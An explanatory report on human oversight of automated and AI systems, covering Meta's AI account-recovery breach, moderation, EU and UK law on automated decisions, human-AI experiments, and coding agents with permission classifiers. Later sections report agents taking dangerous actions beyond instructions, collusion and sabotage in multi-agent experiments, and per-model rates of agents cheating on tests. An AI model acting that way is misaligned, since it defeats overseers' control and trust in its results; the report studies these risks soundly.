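In its March announcement, Meta also launched an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and help users with appeals. It began offering the assistant to some people locked out of their accounts. Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, attackers hijacked 20,225 Instagram accounts through AI-assisted account recovery, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force, both of which briefly displayed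 pro-Iranian images (Krebs on Security, 2026).

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the AI tool had worked as intended, and blamed a bug in separate code. That code failed to check that the email address a person gave belonged to the account, so the system sent password reset links to strangers. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned users that intruders might have seen their private messages, contact details and dates of birth. Meta switched off the tool, cancelled unused links and required new passwords.

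Ian Goldin, a security researcher, told Krebs that attackers can deceive human support agents too. But an attacker would have to deceive many agents to take thousands of accounts, and one of them might notice something odd. A fixed rule would have been more reliable than either a person or a chatbot. If the software had refused every address that didn't match the account, persuasion would not have worked. Knight Capital also lacked a simple automatic block, and its staff could not make up for that by watching. On Instagram, a second login step blocked the attack on accounts that had one.

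The incident shows a gap in how Meta had sorted decisions by risk. Meta had people handle appeals against disabled accounts, because losing an account is serious. A password reset can give someone else control of the whole account, yet Meta advertised it as a routine task for the assistant. Meta's monitoring also seems to have missed the problem for about six weeks. The company says it found the bug on 31 May, the same day word of the method was spreading on Telegram.

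### Context, smaller languages and appeals

Human reviewers are most useful when a post's words or images alone don't show whether it breaks the rules. The same picture can be art or pornography, and the same clip can be news or a recruiting video for a violent group. Older classifiers also had trouble with satire and with words whose meaning was changing. Language models should handle these cases better because they can process a caption, a conversation and a written policy together. Meta says its models understand local slang, coded words and niche subcultures. Its employees say the models still miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. These accounts could both be true if the models have improved greatly but still do worst where they had the fewest training examples.

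Smaller languages are also a hard case for human oversight. A model may produce a fluent decision in a language that nobody on the review team can read, and then no one inside the company can notice if it is wrong. Meta's expansion from about 80 languages to those used by 98% of people online is valuable, but it also increases the number of languages in which human reviewers can't check the model's decisions.

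When one human reviewer misreads a rule, only that person's cases are affected, but a model applies the same misreading everywhere. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, worries about systematic errors affecting millions of decisions, according to OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). An ordinary software bug had a similar effect in late 2025, when it briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake. A single model is easier to correct than thousands of people, provided that someone finds the error.

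Appeals are one of the main ways for users to get a human review. Even before Meta's latest move away from human moderators, many users thought its systems made it hard for an appeal to reach a human, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. Meta's most specific pledge to keep humans involved covers only appeals against disabled accounts, so it can automate much of the rest where the law allows. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act forbids large platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

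Even a good appeals process catches only some kinds of error. Someone whose post is removed knows it and has a reason to complain. When software misses abuse, the victim may never see the post, and a report may achieve nothing. Harrison Dupré notes that Futurism, where she writes, found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta left up after users had reported them. It is unclear whether a person or a machine handled those reports.

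YouTube discovered how much its accuracy had fallen in 2020 partly because it assigned extra staff to appeals, and those staff reversed half of the removals they examined. If a model had judged the appeals and repeated the original mistakes, far fewer videos would have been restored. The success rate of appeals would have stayed low, and YouTube might have taken that as evidence that its software was working well.

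## Laws require a human in the decision, and studies test whether it helps, 2016 to 2026

In 2020 YouTube could decide how many appeals people would judge. Platforms in the European Union now have less freedom, and EU law also calls for human involvement in many decisions about loans, jobs and public services. The rules mostly rest on the assumption that human involvement improves decisions. Experiments support this only partly. On average, people do better with an AI's help than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone.

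### What the rules demand

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about people using their data | No serious decision by automated means alone, with exceptions | May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Online platforms, except small ones | Qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for the rest |
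| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Organisations under UK data law | Safeguards for serious decisions without meaningful human involvement | February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that supply high-risk AI | A design that lets people understand, overrule and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

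The EU adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2016. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. It must then protect the person's interests, usually by letting them contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

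The word "solely" is the weak point, because a bank might try to escape the rule by paying somebody to click "approve". European data regulators advised in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, but their advice left open how much a person has to do.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A person identified as OQ had failed to get a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders, had worked out the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, explains that the judges relied on a finding that a poor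 score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also saw a gap in protection if only the lender had made a decision, because applicants could not then have used Article 22 to make SCHUFA explain its method. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, adds that the court read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. Somebody at the bank was formally in charge, but the court looked at how much the score determined the outcome. By that reasoning, the Polish job profiles look very much like automated decisions, because caseworkers rarely changed them. The court gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, so firms with an override rate of 10% or 20% still have to guess whether their reliance qualifies.

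The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post by software alone, but the platform must let the user complain, and under Article 20(6) it can't decide the complaint solely by automated means. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. But the article sets no minimum time per complaint and doesn't say that a person must read each one, so a platform could argue that one qualified employee supervising a model's answers to thousands of complaints is enough.

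The AI Act, in force since 2024, sets out in much more detail what overseers need. It covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and divides duties between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt.

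The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk.

These duties cover two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, knowledge and power, fairly well, but do little to address the other two. Neither article mentions how much time a reviewer gets per case or deals with employers that reward overseers for speed, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to organise their own staff. The rule on automation bias is also limited, since knowing about a bias doesn't mean a person can resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately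 address design and context as causes of the bias.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in the technical standards and in the national bodies that would check compliance. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The delay covers both Article 14 and Article 26, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support staff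 in learning about the AI they use, rather than ensure that staff know enough about it.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This puts into law the ICO's earlier advice that rubber-stamping does not count. According to a commentary published by Chambers, a legal directory, the test requires that a person have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence it before it takes effect.

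The Act also softened the consequences of failing the test. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. An organisation can usually automate a decision that doesn't use sensitive data, such as health records, if it tells the people affected, lets them put their case, and gives them a way to contest the result and reach a human. The new rules apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

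The British rule may weaken protection for people who never complain, but it also gives employers less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. An employer that wants to automate despite a ban gains a lot by adding a powerless reviewer and calling the decision human. The British rule lets it admit that the decision is automated and offer the safeguards.

The ICO is still working out what "meaningful" requires. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is meant to help organisations tell which of their decisions fall under the new rules. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently.

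On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was answering members of Parliament worried about companies using AI to build better AI, as the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows. His call created no legal duty, and it concerned control over AI systems in general, whereas the 2025 Act concerns single decisions about a person.

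### Green's objection

All these rules depend on people being able to oversee machines. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that people mostly can't. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful" without giving a standard for it.

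Green finds that each approach fails for a different reason. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision in those cases. Discretion doesn't reliably help, because people are bad at knowing when to use it. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct at three times the true rate. US judges often made the opposite mistake and overruled programs that recommended release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The usual methods for making oversight "meaningful" have done poorly in tests. Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, and automation bias persists after training.

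The second part of Green's argument is political: if people can't catch a system's errors, a rule that requires them to try makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

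Oversight rules can also shift blame to lower-ranking staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had put the system's error rate at 96%. The officers had made a mistake, but the chief's department had chosen to use such a system.

The evidence for the first part is strong on average accuracy but has some gaps. Much of it comes from experiments with members of the public. Calling an override harmful also assumes agreement about the goal. A judge who detains more people than the program recommends may consider crimes committed on bail more serious than its designers did, although that can't excuse treating Black and white defendants differently. Green also cites one contrary study, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their screening tool's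 errors.

The second part is harder to test. Green shows that officials and courts used human oversight to defend doubtful systems, but that doesn't mean they would have rejected those systems without it. Some might have run the same software with nobody checking it.

Green does not want that either, and proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, it would have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate they became. For the rest, the agency would ask how much the decision depends on judging individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is for stakes of that size:

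- If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, it can decide mostly or entirely alone. Too much human involvement could make the results worse.
- If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it.
- In mixed cases people should decide by default, and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

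The agency would also have to test whether people can oversee the system, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

This reverses the burden of proof, since oversight would count as ineffective until the agency showed otherwise. It would also be slow and fairly expensive, and a small city might not be able to run two rounds of experiments for every system it considers. A council can also approve a bad system.

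### The case for designing oversight better

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, thinks oversight can work under the right conditions. But its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) begins by listing common assumptions that often turn out to be false. These include the assumptions that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, and that people and machines together do better than either alone.

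The EDPS's examples also suggest why oversight fails. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt program compared tax records with the incomes welfare claimants had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because managers had set volume targets. The EDPS treats this mainly as a failure that better management could have avoided, though Green could cite it as proof that human checks give false comfort.

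The EDPS therefore adopts the conditions of Sterz and colleagues and sets out what an organisation must do to meet them. Reviewers need enough time and must be able to overrule the system without fear for their jobs. Their training should include real examples of the system's failures. Outside auditors should check the reviewers as well as the software, and a second person should examine critical decisions. It also recommends several changes to reviewers' screens, intended to make reviewers think before they accept an answer.

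It cites an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, on 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from an AI that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training reviewers to spot unfairness would do little if they believe their employer doesn't want them to act on it. The result therefore supports the EDPS's emphasis on organisations, but it also supports Green's doubt that adding a person protects anyone.

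The EDPS agrees with Green that oversight can't rescue a system that is unreliable or violates people's rights, and both want public evaluation and approval before such systems go into use. They disagree about how to treat oversight whose value nobody has measured. Green would presume that it doesn't work, while the EDPS would build it as well as possible and develop standard ways to measure it. The AI Act is closer to the EDPS's position. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't specify a test of whether reviewers do so.

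### What experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from studies that compare people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 74 that tested all three. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

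People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The overall figure hides large differences:

| People and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
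| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The last two rows matter most for oversight. In one set of experiments, people did several tasks with the help of an AI's answers. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement many oversight laws are written for.

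A little algebra shows why a better machine is harder to improve on. Suppose an AI gets a share *a* of yes-or-no cases right. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly reverses a share *w* of its correct answers. The final accuracy is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* only if

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

An AI that is right 73% of the time gives about 2.7 correct answers for every wrong one. A reviewer who corrects 80% of its errors improves the results if they turn fewer than about 30% of its correct answers into wrong ones. When the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to 0.8%, and at 99.9% it falls to 0.08%. So as the AI improves, a reviewer who is as good at the job as before can go from helping to harming.

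Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results might not have applied to chatbots and their successors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 their analysis covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the studies are almost all different, so it isn't safe to conclude that the problem has grown.

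Dividing the work seems to help, since people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. The earlier review had little evidence on this, because only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. The new review also found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. The earlier review had not found this, and it conflicts with Green's reading of older studies. These comparisons are exploratory, and experiments that divide the work or provide explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

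The comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most researchers never measured how the AI did by itself. The agents that compiled the data may also have made mistakes, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind those in use in December 2026. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a negligible gain from human review for a mid-2026 model, one of the few results close to the current state of the art.

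It's unclear whether the shortfall will grow with stronger models. It should grow if people keep overruling a machine that is usually right, but shrink towards zero if they learn to accept nearly everything, since a reviewer who never changes an answer can't make the results less accurate. The averages would then appear to show progress even though people were overseeing the machine in name only.

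These experiments mostly measure average performance on tasks that volunteers can finish in one sitting. They provide little evidence about whether people would do the other things oversight is for, such as noticing a slow decline over months or stopping a system on the one day it goes badly wrong.

### When the machine is more accurate

If an AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, and reviewers can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, accuracy is no longer a reason to have a person approve every routine decision. Green accepts this for trustworthy algorithms and decisions that need little discretion. The argument holds only where "accurate" has a clear meaning. A program may predict quite well who will be arrested again, but how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail is a question of values that better predictions can't settle.

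Accountability remains a reason to involve people, but it doesn't require a reviewer for each case. The managers who choose the system, set its thresholds and decide how many reviewers to employ have far more influence over the results. A reviewer with four seconds per case mainly adds a name to the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. For accountability, it makes more sense to hold the managers responsible and require them to show that the system works.

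The case for a human appeal is stronger, because the reviewer may have information that the machine lacked. An applicant can explain that the unpaid debt on their record belongs to someone with the same name. Appealed decisions are also wrong more often than ordinary ones, which makes the reviewer's task easier. If YouTube's reversals in spring 2020 were right, its software was correct in only about half of the appealed cases, and *a*/(1 − *a*) falls to about 1. A reviewer then helps if the share of wrong decisions they correct is larger than the share of correct decisions they spoil, which is fairly easy to achieve.

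But a right to appeal helps only the people who use it. Green notes that many don't know they have it or can't manage the effort, and that a remedy may arrive after the harm. People also need to know roughly why a decision went against them before they can contest it, and OQ wanted that explanation from SCHUFA. So an organisation that relies on appeals still has to check some of the cases that nobody disputes.

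Someone could also reasonably want a person to consider their case even if a machine would be right more often. Green cites research in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. These concerns are a reason to hold a real hearing in serious cases, but not to have someone quickly approve a decision without looking at the file.

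Rare failures are the hardest to judge, because average accuracy gives a disaster and a trivial slip the same weight. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a needless reversal, the ratio a reviewer needs to meet the condition above falls by a factor of 100, from 99 to about 1 for an AI that is right 99% of the time. Keeping reviewers who lower average accuracy can therefore make sense, provided they catch the serious errors.

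An automatic limit is usually better for failures that take seconds, as trading firms learned. When failures build up over weeks, people can contribute more by looking for patterns across many cases and suspending the system if something seems wrong. Article 26 will require organisations to do this for high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

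## AI companies hand work and its review to AI agents, 2021 to 2026

Well before the EU's duties on human overseers take effect, AI companies have handed much of their own programming, and some of the checking, to AI. People found it tedious to approve an AI agent's every step, and did it badly. In tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, software caught far more dangerous commands than people who clicked through approval prompts. It is less clear how well people supervise when they judge only plans and results. Meta planned to shrink whole teams because it expected that a few people could oversee agents doing the rest of the work, then dropped part of the plan.

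### From autocomplete to agents

In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, introduced Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, but the programmer stayed in charge, because a suggestion entered the program only if the programmer accepted it. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) had 95 programmers write a simple web server, and those with Copilot took 56% less time.

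An AI agent needs much less from the person. Given a goal, it reads the files, writes code, runs commands and tests, and tries again if something fails. Anthropic released one such agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI and GitHub released their own in May. GitHub's agent kept the Copilot name, although it could finish a whole task and submit the result for approval.

A year later, some programmers were running several agents at once. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani (2026) wrote, "You used to pair with one AI. Now you manage an agent team." Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy while Claude carries out the work. This arrangement seems to give people a more senior role, much as Boeing's automation was supposed to give pilots more time for decisions, but it also gives Claude what used to be most of a programmer's job.

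### Who reads the code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2026 he put the share at 75% and said that engineers still approved the code. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote 70–90% of the company's code. These figures are hard to compare because the companies don't explain exactly what they count. A line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool and a feature that an agent built overnight may both count as AI-written.

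A second programmer normally reads each code change before it is added to the main program. Anthropic said in March 2026 that this review had become a bottleneck because code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year. It introduced a team of AI agents to review each proposed change, though a person still had to approve it. With the agents, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as wrong.

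In this case, AI seems to have increased checking. Human review had apparently been limited, since five changes in six received no substantive comment, though some of those changes presumably needed none. The number of comments doesn't measure how many faults still reached users. A model that reviews code from a similar model may overlook the same faults.

*Harness engineering* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo, describes how a small team there went further, building a product of about a million lines in five months without typing any of the code by hand. People could review changes but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. The product was a test version for use inside the company, so mistakes probably did less harm than they would in a public product. Gergely Orosz notes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that code from agents that repair existing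 software at Anthropic and Linear, a maker of project-management tools, still needed review before it could be added to the main program.

The people who do the remaining review may also lose practice. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. Some worried that they would lose the skills they needed to check the rest. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators.

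### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

An agent can delete files or send data to the wrong place while it works, before anyone reviews its code, so Claude Code originally asked for permission before it edited a file or ran a command. A programmer might answer hundreds of these prompts in a day, and people gradually stop reading them closely, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

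Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. To find out whether people would notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and nothing dangerous ran, whatever they answered.

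Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89.0%). The testers caught just six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may well be more careful. But the decline within a session fits the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues produced in the laboratory.

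Any automatic check was an improvement for the many users who had already turned off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

That check is auto mode. Claude can freely read files and edit those inside the project, since programmers can inspect and undo such edits. Most other actions go to the classifier. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks what it blocks. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. Human approval has become the exception, since a person gets involved only after three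 blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The classifier did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had tried to take a dangerous action that went beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user has an advantage here because they know what they meant. The set is small, and it somewhat favours human reviewers because it includes actions that an employee had refused.

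Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

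Auto mode required an administrator's approval when it launched in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. On 14 August it became the default for individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The company had first called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, but later found it safer than a typical user. The two assessments are compatible because careful reviewers seem to be rare. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but someone who no longer watches each step may not notice that such a change is coming.

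### Fading attention or better monitoring?

People who stop approving every action may have stopped overseeing the agent, or they may have found a better way to do it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has evidence for both. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But interruptions also became more common. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

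Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

An interruption shows that somebody was watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions help get the work done, but they don't show whether the user would spot a dangerous command. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and nobody knows how many of those they should have stopped. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been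 more skilled, or more trusting, from the start.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Like a falling override rate, the drop in interventions could mean that the tool was working better, that people were paying less attention, or both.

More worryingly, in software that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, so people tend to be least involved where the work is hardest to check. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only when the model detects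 its own uncertainty. Most of the actions were low-risk and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's own classifications.

There is strong evidence that human oversight fades when people approve single commands. Testers missed about six in seven dangerous commands, and replacing their approval with a classifier probably made users safer. People appear to use their judgment more on plans, so it is reasonable to move their attention there. It is still unproven that they also monitor a running agent well. Anthropic could test this by planting errors in experienced users' unattended sessions and counting how many the users stop, as it did with the approval prompts.

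### One researcher, then none

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. One researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days, and they wrote 13 million lines, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need about 150 days to read them all. Nobody has to read them, because the agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem, which is far less work.

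By November, a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. One agent led and assigned work to the other 999. People had given the team 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first attempt. A person trying to watch all the agents would have had less than two minutes for each during the entire run. Anthropic relied on limits and automatic checks instead. Each agent worked in a sealed-off environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions.

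Trading firms made a similar change when orders became too fast for people to approve. But most software has nothing as strict as the proof checker Lean to check it. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, without active human intervention, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions. The compiler could build Linux, a large and demanding operating system. That is an impressive test, but it can't show that the compiler handles every other program correctly.

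Teams of agents also have problems that a single agent doesn't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It also warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

How much checking an agent needs depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat, meaning they pass a test without doing the task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table also uses results from a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

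| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash for similar tasks would soon find that it needs to check the results. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a reviewer would see 124 honest runs for every dishonest one, which makes it harder to stay alert. The figures don't cover honest mistakes, and rates may differ on other work. They may also differ when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread between agents even after an AI reviewer has rejected it.

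### Meta automates its risk reviews

Meta has also automated part of how it decides whether its products are safe to launch. For years, human reviewers assessed whether a new feature might invade privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content, and a feature could not launch until they approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, NPR, May 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

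Under Meta's plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet. The team then confirms that it has met them. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when the team asks. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, would keep human experts for new and complex problems, and would audit the automated decisions. According to the documents, it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

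Routine changes probably don't need an expert, and freeing experts for the difficult ones could improve the reviews. The questionnaire is the weak point, because the people who answer it want to launch their product and may not be experts on privacy or child safety. Polish caseworkers could influence their program's results by adjusting the answers they typed in, and a product team could do the same, deliberately or not. If the answers make a risky feature look routine, no expert will see it unless an audit happens to pick it.

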